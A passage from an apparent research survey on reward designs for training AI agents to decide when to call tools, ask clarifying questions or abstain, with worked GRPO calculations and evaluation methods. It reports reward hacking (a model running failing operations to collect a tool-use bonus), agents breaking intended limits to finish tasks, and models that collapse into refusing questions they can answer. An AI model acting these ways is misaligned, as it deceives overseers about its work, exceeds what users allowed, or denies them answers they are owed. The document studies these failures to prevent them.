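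| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 60.2 | 63.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 46.8 | 51.6 | 2.87 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 49.3 | 55.1 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, search | 48.7 | 52.2 | 3.04 | 2.11 |

Scores rose everywhere, so there is little sign that EAPO suppressed calls the agents needed. EAPO also changes how much weight individual tokens get in training, which accounts for part of the gain. On the search benchmark HotpotQA, removing the reward shaping raised searches from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and lowered F1 from 54.1 to 51.2. The paper doesn't test the method without its forced attempts, so their contribution is unknown.

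In these results, EAPO leaves many needless calls in place. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.2% of grade-school maths problems without tools. After EAPO, it solved 92.0% and made 1.01 calls per problem, most of them probably needless. AdaTIR removed nearly all such calls from a model of the same size.

Varying β made almost no difference in the first 25 training steps. According to the paper, this was because the model still failed often, so *d* was high and the number of calls hardly affected the reward. Setting β to 0 led to more calls without better results. The paper acknowledges that existing benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems, and that a proper test of tool overuse would need questions ranging from easy to hard.

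### Asking a judge whether each call was necessary

A developer can also have another model label each call. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spurious Tool Use* to fix a different fault, in which an agent calls a tool because of an irrelevant cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running code. In one version, every factual question began with a meaningless source tag that mentioned a web index.

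After training, adding the tag to grade-school maths problems raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. An agent can therefore seem to recognise when it needs a tool while responding to a cue that happened to accompany that need in training. With another cue, an instruction about answer format, the shortcut appeared when at least 80% of the training examples containing the instruction were search questions, and almost disappeared at 70%.

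To correct this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano judge whether each call was necessary, based on the question, the type of tool and the text the agent sent to the tool. They penalised each unnecessary call by 0.5. On the same maths problems, the search rate fell to 0.2% with or without the tag, and accuracy on tagged problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

Those results show that the penalty removed needless searches, but not that the agents still searched when they needed to. Yang and colleagues report the penalised agents' results only on maths, where search is never needed, so an agent that had stopped searching would have done just as well. They also trained each version only once.

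The judge may penalise calls that the agent needs, because its instructions define a call as necessary only if "a competent model" couldn't answer correctly without it. A small agent may need a calculator or a search that a stronger model could do without. In the group of eight, if the judge accepts every call, the advantages are the same as for correctness alone. If it rejects every call because a better model would know the answer, each call gets the flat penalty of 0.5, and the five failed guesses again get an advantage of +0.21. The judge also doesn't see earlier calls, so it can't detect a third search that repeats the first.

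Even if every use were correctly labelled as needed or needless, penalising the needless ones could still cut needed ones too. Liang and colleagues penalised needless "I don't know" answers, and this also reduced the needed ones.

### Measuring whether the tool helps this model

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, avoid the problem of the overqualified judge by testing the agent itself. Their agent answers questions about images and can call specialist tools, including ones that read text, count objects and locate things. Before reinforcement learning, they label each training question in two steps:

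1. The model answers 16 times without tools. If it is right nine to 15 times, the question can join the "ordinary" group, and if it is always right they drop it.
2. If it is right eight times or fewer, it answers eight more times with tools available but optional. The question counts as a strong case for the tool if at least two correct attempts used a tool and at most one correct attempt didn't. It counts as a weak case if exactly one correct attempt used a tool.

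The labels then set the size of a bonus, *w*, which is 0.5 for strong cases, 0.2 for weak ones and 0 for ordinary questions. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}+w\,R_{\text{tool}}-0.05\max(0,\,n-6)$$

where $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct and the agent used at least one tool without an error, and *n* is the number of calls.

If the question in the group of eight is a strong case, ToolVision's bonus raises the rewards of both correct attempts equally. Normalisation then cancels the bonus, so the advantages are the same as for correctness alone. The bonus does change the advantages when the group also contains a lucky guess. The guess then gets an advantage of +0.76 and the two correct attempts with tools get +1.51 each, so ToolVision favours using the tool, whereas HDPO and EAPO favour the guess.

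Mao and colleagues also tried two simpler rewards. When they gave no bonus for tool use, calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. When they gave a bonus of 0.2 on every question, the agent made more calls that served no purpose, such as displaying the same image again or rotating it. It also did worse than ToolVision on all nine benchmarks, by 18.1 points on one of them. On V* it scored 77.0%, compared with 85.9% for ToolVision.

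After training, ToolVision's agent called the counting tool on every question in a counting benchmark. That seems justified, because the untrained model's counts were off by 44.7 objects on average, compared with 14.8 for the tool and 11.6 for the trained agent. In a text-reading benchmark, the agent used the specialist tool to read text on 84% of questions. Mao and colleagues don't report how many of those questions the trained agent could have answered without the tool.

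The labels are flawed because the second step never compares success rates with and without tools. If a model could answer a question correctly half the time unaided, but called a tool out of habit in all eight attempts of the second step, with no benefit, it would be right about four times, always after a call. The question would then count as a strong case. Many models do call tools they don't need, although Mao and colleagues reason that a model that can answer directly will do so. Requiring a higher success rate with tools than without would be safer.

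The labels also stay fixed while the agent improves. If it learns to answer a question without the tool, the bonus still rewards it for calling the tool. This error leads the agent to overuse the tool rather than stop calling it, and ToolVision does little to limit overuse. Its penalty for making more than six calls applied to only 297 of 198,656 training attempts.

### Setting a floor and a ceiling

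A developer who can't tell which uses are needed can at least stop the total from reaching zero. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in on images and pick out video frames. After learning these operations by imitation, the model used them in about 55% of attempts. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers then reduced the rate to zero within 240 steps. Su and colleagues say this happened because the model was still clumsy with the operations and many training questions didn't require them.

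They therefore set two limits. At least a share *H* of the attempts at each question should use a visual operation, and no attempt should use more than *N*. They add both to the reward for correctness, *r*:

$$r'=r+\alpha\max(H-\text{rate},\,0)\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{used}}+\beta\min(N-n,\,0)$$

Here "rate" is the share of attempts at the question that used an operation, $\mathbf{1}_{\text{used}}$ is 1 for an attempt that used one, and *n* is the number of operations. Su and colleagues set *H* to 0.3, *N* to 1, α to 0.5 and β to 0.05. The bonus shrinks as the rate rises towards 30% and is zero above it.

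Three of the eight attempts in the group used the tool (37.5%), so there is no bonus. The two extra calls in the longest attempt reduce its reward by 0.1 in total. The advantages are +1.85 for the correct attempt with one call, +1.61 for the correct attempt with three, and −0.58 for each wrong attempt.

The floor matters once the behaviour becomes rare. Suppose only one of eight attempts uses the tool and all eight fail. If the reward depended only on correctness, all eight would score the same and the group would have no effect on training. The bonus gives the attempt that used the tool 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or about 0.09, and group normalisation turns that into an advantage of +2.65. This amplification makes small penalties dangerous, but here it reinforces a behaviour that is disappearing. The bonus has no effect if none of the attempts uses the tool, so a floor has to be in place before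 the behaviour is gone.

With the bonus, use of the operations fell for 50 steps, stayed level for about 150 and then climbed to 80%. The final model did better than the one trained without the bonus on all four benchmarks:

| Training | V* | TallyQA | MVBench | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| With the bonus | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |

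The final rate is far above the 30% floor, so the model was no longer receiving the bonus by then. The bonus had kept the model practising the operations until they were worth using without the bonus.

A bonus for any tool use is easy to exploit. One model was first trained to imitate only examples in which every operation succeeded. During reinforcement learning, it ran operations that failed, ignored the error messages and answered from its first impression of the image. It still collected the bonus, along with the reward for the correct answer.

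Use of the operations can also fall to zero. A model that skipped the imitation stage used them in about 20% of attempts at first, then stopped. Its accuracy was 23.2% when it used them and 49.5% when it didn't, a gap of about 0.26 in expected reward. It may have used them on harder questions, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, the bonus can't exceed 0.09 with eight attempts per question, so using the operations didn't increase the expected reward.

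### Setting a rate instead of a price

The limits in Pixel Reasoner come from *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which a developer specifies a rate for the behaviour and the training algorithm finds the price that produces it. To keep the rate above *H*, the algorithm adds a bonus λ for each use and adjusts it as training goes on:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(H-\text{rate})\big)$$

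where η is a small step size. The bonus keeps growing while the rate is too low and shrinks once it is high enough. Su and colleagues mention this option but kept their coefficients fixed for simplicity. An adjustable bonus could have grown until it outweighed the accuracy gap in the model that skipped imitation, although that might only have produced more pointless operations.

A ceiling works in the same way, with a penalty that rises while the behaviour is too frequent and falls when it is too rare. The assistant described earlier sees a warning sign on 13.5% of its tasks and stops asking questions once the penalty for each exceeds about 0.148. If the developer limits questions to 10% of tasks instead of fixing the penalty, the penalty settles near 0.148 and the assistant asks on about three-quarters of the tasks with the sign. This preserves questions without requiring the developer to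 guess the right penalty. Min and colleagues likewise adjusted the penalty for requesting help to fit a budget.

But a limit on the total applies equally to needed and needless uses. The assistant in this example would ask questions on only 59% of the ambiguous tasks, down from 80%. To protect the needed questions directly, the developer would have to label the ambiguous tasks and set a minimum rate of questions on them.

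A ceiling can also turn back into a flat penalty. The standard term for a ceiling, −λ(*n* − *N*), gives an attempt extra reward for every call below the limit *N*. The constant λ*N* cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, leaving a flat penalty of λ per call as long as λ is above zero. Su and colleagues avoid this by penalising only the calls above *N*.

Group normalisation causes the other difficulty. When the attempts in a group differ only in cost, a λ close to zero affects the update as strongly as a large one. Constrained training with GRPO would probably need to skip dividing by the standard deviation or, as HDPO does, normalise the cost separately and apply its weight afterwards.

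### Allowing slack before charging

A penalty can also start only above a budget, as in *Synthesize and Reward*. If a task's reference solution makes $n_{\text{ref}}$ calls, the agent's budget *B* and its penalty are

$$B=n_{\text{ref}}+\lceil 0.5\,n_{\text{ref}}\rceil,\qquad R_{\text{efficiency}}=-0.5\,\frac{\max(0,\,n-B)}{B}$$

and the penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward. An agent gains nothing by making fewer calls than the budget allows, so the penalty itself never rewards skipping a needed call. The training data also includes tasks on which no tool is useful, and there any call reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

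If the reference solution for the question in the group of eight uses one call, the budget is two. The attempt with three calls loses only about 0.04, and its advantage is +1.69, compared with +1.78 for the attempt with one call.

Experiments with Qwen3-4B suggest that the slack is important:

| Penalty | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
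| Without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On two of the three benchmarks, a penalty without slack was worse than no penalty. In these results, the combined loss of about 9 points comes from keeping the penalty and removing the slack, although the paper describes it as the effect of removing the penalty. Removing the penalty led to a loss of between 5 and 6 points. Each row appears to report a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

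A slack budget doesn't penalise every needless call. If the reference solution takes four calls and the budget allows six, an agent that could finish in three can make six without penalty. The budget also penalises calls the agent needs if the reference solution takes a shortcut the agent can't follow.

Limits on an attempt's length can also act as a hidden penalty. If training stopped every attempt after two calls and marked unfinished ones wrong, the attempt in the group of eight that needed three calls would get −0.38, the same as a failed guess. Kim and colleagues avoided this by leaving out overlong attempts, but then nothing discourages an agent from getting stuck in a loop.

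### Comparing the designs

The next table gives the advantages in the group of eight, then in the same group with one of the five guesses made correct. The ToolVision row holds if the question is a strong case for the tool, and the slack budget row holds if the reference solution has one call.

| Design | Failed guess | One call, correct | Three calls, correct | With a lucky guess: the guess | With a lucky guess: one call, correct |
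|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Flat cost of 0.5 | +0.21 | +1.88 | −1.46 | +2.02 | +0.94 |
| HDPO | −0.58 | +1.88 | +1.58 | +1.49 | +1.25 |
| EAPO | −0.57 | +1.99 | +1.44 | +1.75 | +1.16 |
| ToolVision | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +0.76 | +1.51 |
| Pixel Reasoner | −0.58 | +1.85 | +1.61 | +1.36 | +1.36 |
| Slack budget | −0.58 | +1.78 | +1.69 | +1.32 | +1.32 |

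When no guess happens to be right, every design except the flat penalty discourages the failed guesses about equally. When a guess is right by luck, only ToolVision still favours using the tool, because it measured beforehand how the model performs on that question. But ToolVision does very little to cut needless calls. A developer could combine its measurements with HDPO's comparison, penalising calls on ordinary questions but not on those where the measurements show a strong need for the tool. None of these papers tests that combination.

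| Design | What the developer must know | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDPO | Which attempts are correct | Calls on questions that no attempt solves without the tool | Lucky guesses count as economy, and moderately useful calls can die out once they are rare |
| EAPO | Which attempts are correct, with some made without tools | The fewest calls that have worked | One lucky guess makes needed calls look wasteful, and many needless calls remain |
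| Necessity judge | Whether each call was necessary, according to another model | Calls that the judge accepts | A judge that is too strict restores the flat cost |
| ToolVision | How the agent performs with and without tools before training | Successful tool use on questions where the tool seemed to help | Habitual calls can earn the label, and labels go out of date |
| Floor, as in Pixel Reasoner | A minimum rate and a large enough bonus | Continued practice with the behaviour | The agent performs empty actions for the bonus, or the bonus is too small |
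| Constrained reinforcement learning | A target rate | The total rate | Needed uses can disappear while needless ones fill the quota |
| Slack budget | Roughly how many calls each task takes | Calls within the budget | Needless calls within the budget go unpenalised |
| Leaving out overlong attempts | Which attempts hit the limit | Long attempts that might have succeeded | Nothing discourages endless ones |

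## Can the decision to act be trained or set separately?

In most of the designs so far, one model learns both how and when to perform a behaviour. A developer who has penalised the behaviour too heavily may have to retrain the whole model. Alternatively, the developer can leave the skill alone and train or set only the decision, through a single token that the model writes first, a small separate model like BACE's chooser, or a threshold that the developer can change after training.

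### One token that selects a mode

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between long reasoning and a short answer. The first token of each response is a control token that selects the mode. The model first learned to imitate both a long and a short solution to each problem, so that it could produce either on demand. During reinforcement learning, it then received a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, somewhat less for a correct long one, and −1 for any wrong answer.

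Ordinary GRPO handled this choice badly. It averages the training signal over all the tokens in a response, so the control token gets a weight of about 1/500 in a 500-token response and 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token one. Fang and colleagues argue that training therefore updates the token for long reasoning too slowly. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses in each update were long, and the model chose short answers for easy and hard problems alike.

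If long attempts at a problem succeed and short ones fail, the successes make the long mode more likely and the failures make the short mode less likely, so length alone doesn't push the choice in the wrong direction. But hard problems draw longer responses, which carry less weight in training the choice. The original model averaged 1,919 tokens on grade-school problems and 18,063 on AIME, so a long attempt at an AIME problem would get about a ninth of the weight of one at a grade-school problem. Once short answers dominate, most of the evidence for long reasoning comes from the few remaining long attempts, which have the smallest weights.

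The remedy, Decoupled GRPO, gives the control token a fixed weight α. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the GRPO term for token *t*, and token 0 is the control token, each response contributes

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_0+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_t$$

With α = 1/1000, the control token gets half its ordinary weight in a 500-token response and five times its ordinary weight in a 5,000-token one.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Thinkless | Tokens, original | Tokens, Thinkless | Responses with long reasoning |
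|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |

The model reasoned at length more often on harder benchmarks, as a developer would want. Its clearest loss was 4.2 points on MATH-500, and the imitation stage probably caused more than half of it. After that stage, the model scored at most 83.6%, even when the researchers manually inserted the long-reasoning token.

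A larger α isn't necessarily better. With α at 0.5, the model settled its choices sooner. Short answers improve during training, so a model that chooses too early can assign a problem to long reasoning when it could later have learned to solve it briefly.

### The choice can still collapse

Putting the decision to act in a single token doesn't protect it from a penalty. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions and allowed only two first tokens, one to answer and one to refuse. A correct answer earned a point, a wrong one lost points and a refusal earned 0. They mixed the questions so that answering all of them would lose points overall.

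Che and colleagues also followed 500 separate questions from the group that the model answered well. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering even though it still had the knowledge.

The reward updates from the hard questions caused this. When the researchers removed those updates and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000. The earlier toy model failed in a similar way, because common cases moved a parameter that rare cases also depended on.

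A KL term doesn't prevent the collapse. Let *p* be the probability of answering, *v* its logit, $v_0$ the reference model's logit and *m* the expected score for answering. The objective changes with *v* at a rate of

$$p(1-p)\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) multiplies both the reward and the pull back towards the reference model, so both shrink as *p* approaches zero. In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter model, answering collapsed just as fast and took more than 6,000 updates to return.

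Che and colleagues propose taking the choice out of training. The model always answers, and the system also produces a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$2Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

With the squared term, the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. On its own, the term would also reward the model for being reliably wrong. With honest confidence, a question the model gets right 30% of the time would earn 0.79 on average, while one it always gets wrong would earn 1. Adding 2*Y* raises the 0.79 to 1.39 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

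After training, the developer chooses the confidence threshold below which the system withholds an answer. In the small model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A separate linear classifier supplied the confidence in these runs, so they don't show whether a model could learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

### Thresholds that a developer can move

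Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method, TAPS, in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They first train the model with GRPO to answer correctly, with no option to abstain. They then fit a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is right. The system withholds answers that score below a threshold.

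They compared TAPS with TruthRL, which rewards abstention during training. They set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions, then measured how often those answers were wrong. The table shows averages across three models and three sets of factual questions. The middle column shows results for the original model with a probe and threshold but without the accuracy training.

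| TruthRL's reward for abstaining | Wrong answers, TruthRL | Wrong answers, threshold only | Wrong answers, TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

TAPS made fewer errors in 17 of the 27 comparisons, and 1.49 points fewer on average. That average depends on Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was 5.05 points better; on the other two models, it was 0.30 points worse. TAPS would still be preferable if the results were tied, because a developer can move its threshold without retraining the model.

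Zhang and colleagues also worked out why TruthRL beats a threshold alone. If a system answers a share *c* of the questions, and the original model's error rate was $r_0$, the error rate among its answers is

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% when answers were withheld using a threshold on how well ten sampled answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to withhold, and its advantage came from better answers.

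It also gave the developer less control. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 changed the share of questions answered by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. This may depend on the task, because the same increase changed abstention by 18 points in the earlier CRAG experiment, where the model had retrieved documents. Adding a threshold to a model that already refuses doesn't restore full control, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines.

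A system can also stop partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assign a fixed value to abstaining, which might represent the worth of passing the problem to a person. They then apply the same expected-value rule at every token. A probe estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right, and the system halts when that chance falls below the fixed value.

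The rule can halt too early. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.5 and the current chance of success is 0.4, but the next few lines will show whether it is really 0.9 or 0.1. Waiting for those lines and then deciding is worth 0.65. Davidov and colleagues prove that, given accurate estimates, their rule does at least as well as never halting. Their proof that no other rule does better also requires that the underlying model already answers as well as possible.

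The estimates were useful, particularly on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 solved 16% unaided. When the system withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best fixed-point method. These figures are the most favourable because the system answered only one problem in ten.

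To withhold a given share of answers, a developer only needs the probe to rank them well. Setting the value of abstaining directly is harder because the probe's probabilities must be accurate for the system to stop at the right point.

### Deciding on tool calls from the model's internal state

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MeCo, a method that uses a probe to decide whether a model needs a tool. To build the probe, the researchers give the model pairs of prompts, one calling for strong awareness of its own limits and the other for weak awareness, and find the direction in which its internal state differs between them. The model is then asked whether it needs a tool for a request, and answers yes or no. MeCo scores the model's internal state at that word along the same direction and corrects answers that look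 unreliable, using separate thresholds for yes and no.

The table gives the share of correct decisions on Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 requests, when the prompt contained only an instruction and the request. In the second column, the decisions come from a threshold on the model's probability of outputting "yes", with no probe.

| Model | Its own answer | Threshold on "yes" | MeCo | Its own answer after fine-tuning |
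|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% | 77.7% |

For Mistral-7B, most of the gain came from an adjustable threshold, and the probe added little. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples did better than MeCo for the two smaller models, but the improvement didn't always carry over to other decisions. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether one particular tool was relevant to a request, fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 80.3% to 61.0%, and adding MeCo raised it only to 70.3%. Li and colleagues measured only these decisions, not whether the models then used the tools correctly and completed the tasks.

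### A second policy that calls for help

Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, took a robot navigator that already worked in simulated buildings, froze it, and trained a small second policy to choose at each step between letting it continue and calling an operator. During training, a program that knew the shortest path played the operator. Each step under the operator's control incurred a penalty of

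$$\lambda_h\,(1-c_t)\,\frac{h_t}{h_t+a_t}$$

where $h_t$ and $a_t$ count the operator's and the robot's actions so far, and $c_t$ is the gap between the second policy's probabilities of asking and not asking. The uncertainty $1-c_t$ therefore makes hesitant requests expensive and confident ones nearly free.

| Penalty weight $\lambda_h$ | Reached the goal | Actions by the operator |
|---|---|---|
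| 0 | 95.9% | 71.4% |
| 0.5 | 90.6% | 30.0% |
| 1.0 | 62.2% | 12.6% |
| No operator | 52.3% | 0% |

The first increase in the penalty removed 41 points of operator actions and lowered success by 5 points. The second removed only 17 more points of operator actions but lowered success by 28. For each point of help removed, the second increase lowered success about 13 times as much, so the agent probably needed much of that help. The navigator was frozen throughout, so changes in its skill can't explain the difference. Few of the experiments on tool calls can be interpreted this clearly, although Igbinedion and Karaman report only one result for each penalty weight.

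The policy trained with a weight of 0.5 also worked when a real person helped the robot in a simulated building it had never seen. The robot reached 13 of 14 goals with the person supplying 23% of the actions, compared with one of 14 by itself. Fourteen attempts are too few to show how reliably the policy detects when it needs help in new buildings.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method that reduces a robot's requests for help without penalising them. It is designed for robots that learn by trial and error and sometimes enter states they can't recover from, for instance by knocking an object off a table. A classifier estimates the probability that the robot can still recover, and the robot asks a person to reset the scene when that estimate falls below 0.5. The reward penalises entering an irreversible state, so the robot learns to avoid those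 states and needs less help.

The person also labels some of the states the robot passed through. Every state before a recoverable one is also recoverable, and every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first irreversible state by repeatedly halving the sequence. This takes about 17 labels for 100,000 steps. On two object-handling tasks, the robot needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one per 25,000 steps.

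This trigger works only if someone can undo the damage. A coding assistant that asked for help after deleting the only copy of a client's records would be too late, so its classifier would have to evaluate the deletion beforehand.

### Poor signals and unused skills

All these triggers depend on a signal of need, which may fail in situations unlike those in training. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, their classifier can misjudge them and delay the request for help. The probe in *Knowing When to Quit* transferred between grade-school and competition problems with little loss, but both sets were mathematics. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark for a harder case, where an agent trains without an expert and must then decide when to hand over control to one in a changed environment.

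A trigger can also go out of date when the model changes. In the TAPS experiments, accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, most severely in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes stayed more reliable because the researchers refitted them after training. If a developer updates an agent but keeps its old trigger, the agent could fail to act when it needs to, even though the developer penalised nothing.

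Keeping the choice separate doesn't guarantee that the skill survives. If the trigger never selects a behaviour during training, the model doesn't practise it, while updates for other tasks keep changing the parameters that behaviour relies on. It is encouraging that forced answers stayed 94% to 97% correct, but the test was easy because the reward gradient was zero once the model refused everything, so little could damage its knowledge. Freezing the model prevents decay but also further improvement. A developer who wants to keep training could force the behaviour in a small share of attempts, much as EAPO forces attempts without tools, and check that the agent can still do it well.

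## How can a developer tell whether needed uses have survived?

Forcing an agent to ask a question shows that it still can, but not that it asks at the right moments. To test that, a developer has to give the agent tasks where the developer already knows whether a question is needed.

### Two agents with the same total

Suppose an agent needs to ask a question on 100 of 10,000 tasks. Agents A and B each ask on 189 tasks, so anyone watching only the overall rate would think they behave alike.

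| | Needed, asks | Needed, doesn't ask | Not needed, asks | Not needed, doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 10 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Agent B | 5 | 95 | 184 | 9,716 |

These four counts give several measures. The last column adds an agent that never asks.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of asking | 1.89% | 1.89% | 0% |
| Needed-use recall | 90% | 5% | 0% |
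| Share of other tasks with a needless question | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Precision (share of questions that were needed) | 47.6% | 2.6% | – |
| Share of tasks with the right decision | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% |

By the measure in the bottom row, the agent that never asks is the best of the three, because 99% of tasks don't need a question. Average success also barely distinguishes A from B. If a guess works half the time and every other task succeeds, A completes 99.95% of tasks and B about 99.5%.

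Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common the need is. If half of the test tasks needed a question, B's precision would rise from 2.6% to 73% with no change in its behaviour. Recall and the rate of needless questions don't depend on this mix, so a developer can measure them on a test set with many tasks that need a question, then calculate the precision to expect in deployment. Ma and colleagues made a similar split for zooming, separating the questions their model got wrong without the tool from those it got right.

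Some benchmarks combine precision *P* and recall *R* into one score, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 to stop agents from earning a high score by asking about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing facts scores 14.5%. But F1 can rank agents wrongly when a developer wants to know whether needed questions have survived. On the benchmark's software tasks, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 35.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 29.9%, although Claude obtained more of the missing facts (34.6% against 27.0%) and solved more tasks (9.4% against 1.3%).

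An agent that has almost stopped asking questions can have high precision while missing needed ones, because it may ask only the most obvious. When prompted directly to clarify coding requests, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 59.32% in *CONTRA* but a recall of only 15.12%. The same problem affects gain per question, a measure in *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks. An agent that asked only once, in the clearest case, could have an excellent gain per question and almost no recall.

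### How many needed cases are enough?

If 1% of tasks need the behaviour, a general test of 1,000 tasks will contain about ten needed cases, too few to detect anything but a very large drop. An agent that used to ask in 90% of needed cases and now asks in 70% would still have a 38% chance of asking in at least eight of the ten.

Even a perfect result on ten cases means little. If the agent fails to ask in a share *f* of needed cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

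$$f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Needed cases, no failures | Failure rate could be as high as | Random tasks required at a 1% need rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

Three failures in 300 would raise the limit to about 2.6%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much damage a failure would do. It might be low enough for questions about formatting, but not for questions that prevent an agent from deleting the only copy of a client's records.

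To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, a developer needs to test the agent on about 200 cases where the behaviour is needed, both before and after the penalty. Using the same cases for both versions makes a change easier to detect. Suppose only the old version asks in 25 cases, and only the new version asks in five. If the penalty had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

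Repeated attempts at one case don't count as new cases, so 300 attempts at 30 tasks can't support the 1% limit. But they can show whether an agent with a recall of 50% always asks in half of the cases and never in the rest, or asks half the time in every case. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each agent three times on tasks with unclear or missing information. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once on 39.9% of them but all three times on only 11.0%. An agent that still asks occasionally is also easier to retrain than one that never does.

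### Building matched pairs

Since random sampling finds so few needed cases, developers usually have to construct them. The most informative design is a *matched pair*, two versions of a task that differ only in whether the agent needs the behaviour. In the two-folder example, both versions would contain the request "clear out the old test data" and the same files, but in one version only one folder would fit the description. An agent that recognises the need will ask in the ambiguous version and act without asking in the clear one. An agent that asks in both is asking indiscriminately, and one that asks in neither may have lost the behaviour.

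Huang and colleagues made seven versions of each of 48 practical tasks. One version specifies everything, and each of the other six leaves the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent may do either ambiguous or missing. They score all seven against the same intended task. To keep the missing information from appearing elsewhere, they compare tool names, tool descriptions and error messages as well as the request.

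The results illustrate why an agent may need to ask about a task even when it can complete it without asking. With ambiguous limits, agents completed 72.3% of tasks, close to the 77.0% they completed with full instructions. But they obeyed the intended limits in only 46.6% of runs, compared with 98.7% with full instructions.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the fully specified version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 33.7% to 36.8% when the limits were ambiguous. The agents seem to have asked mostly when they couldn't otherwise finish, and rarely when they could finish by doing something forbidden. An agent that deletes the wrong folder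 can still finish its task, so a test set made up of tasks that leave the agent stuck would overestimate its recall in such cases.

A needed case also has to contain some sign of the need. When Huang and colleagues left the limits out, success was 0.0%, but an agent with no sign that a rule exists may have little reason to ask about it. Such a failure is therefore weak evidence that a penalty has removed questions.

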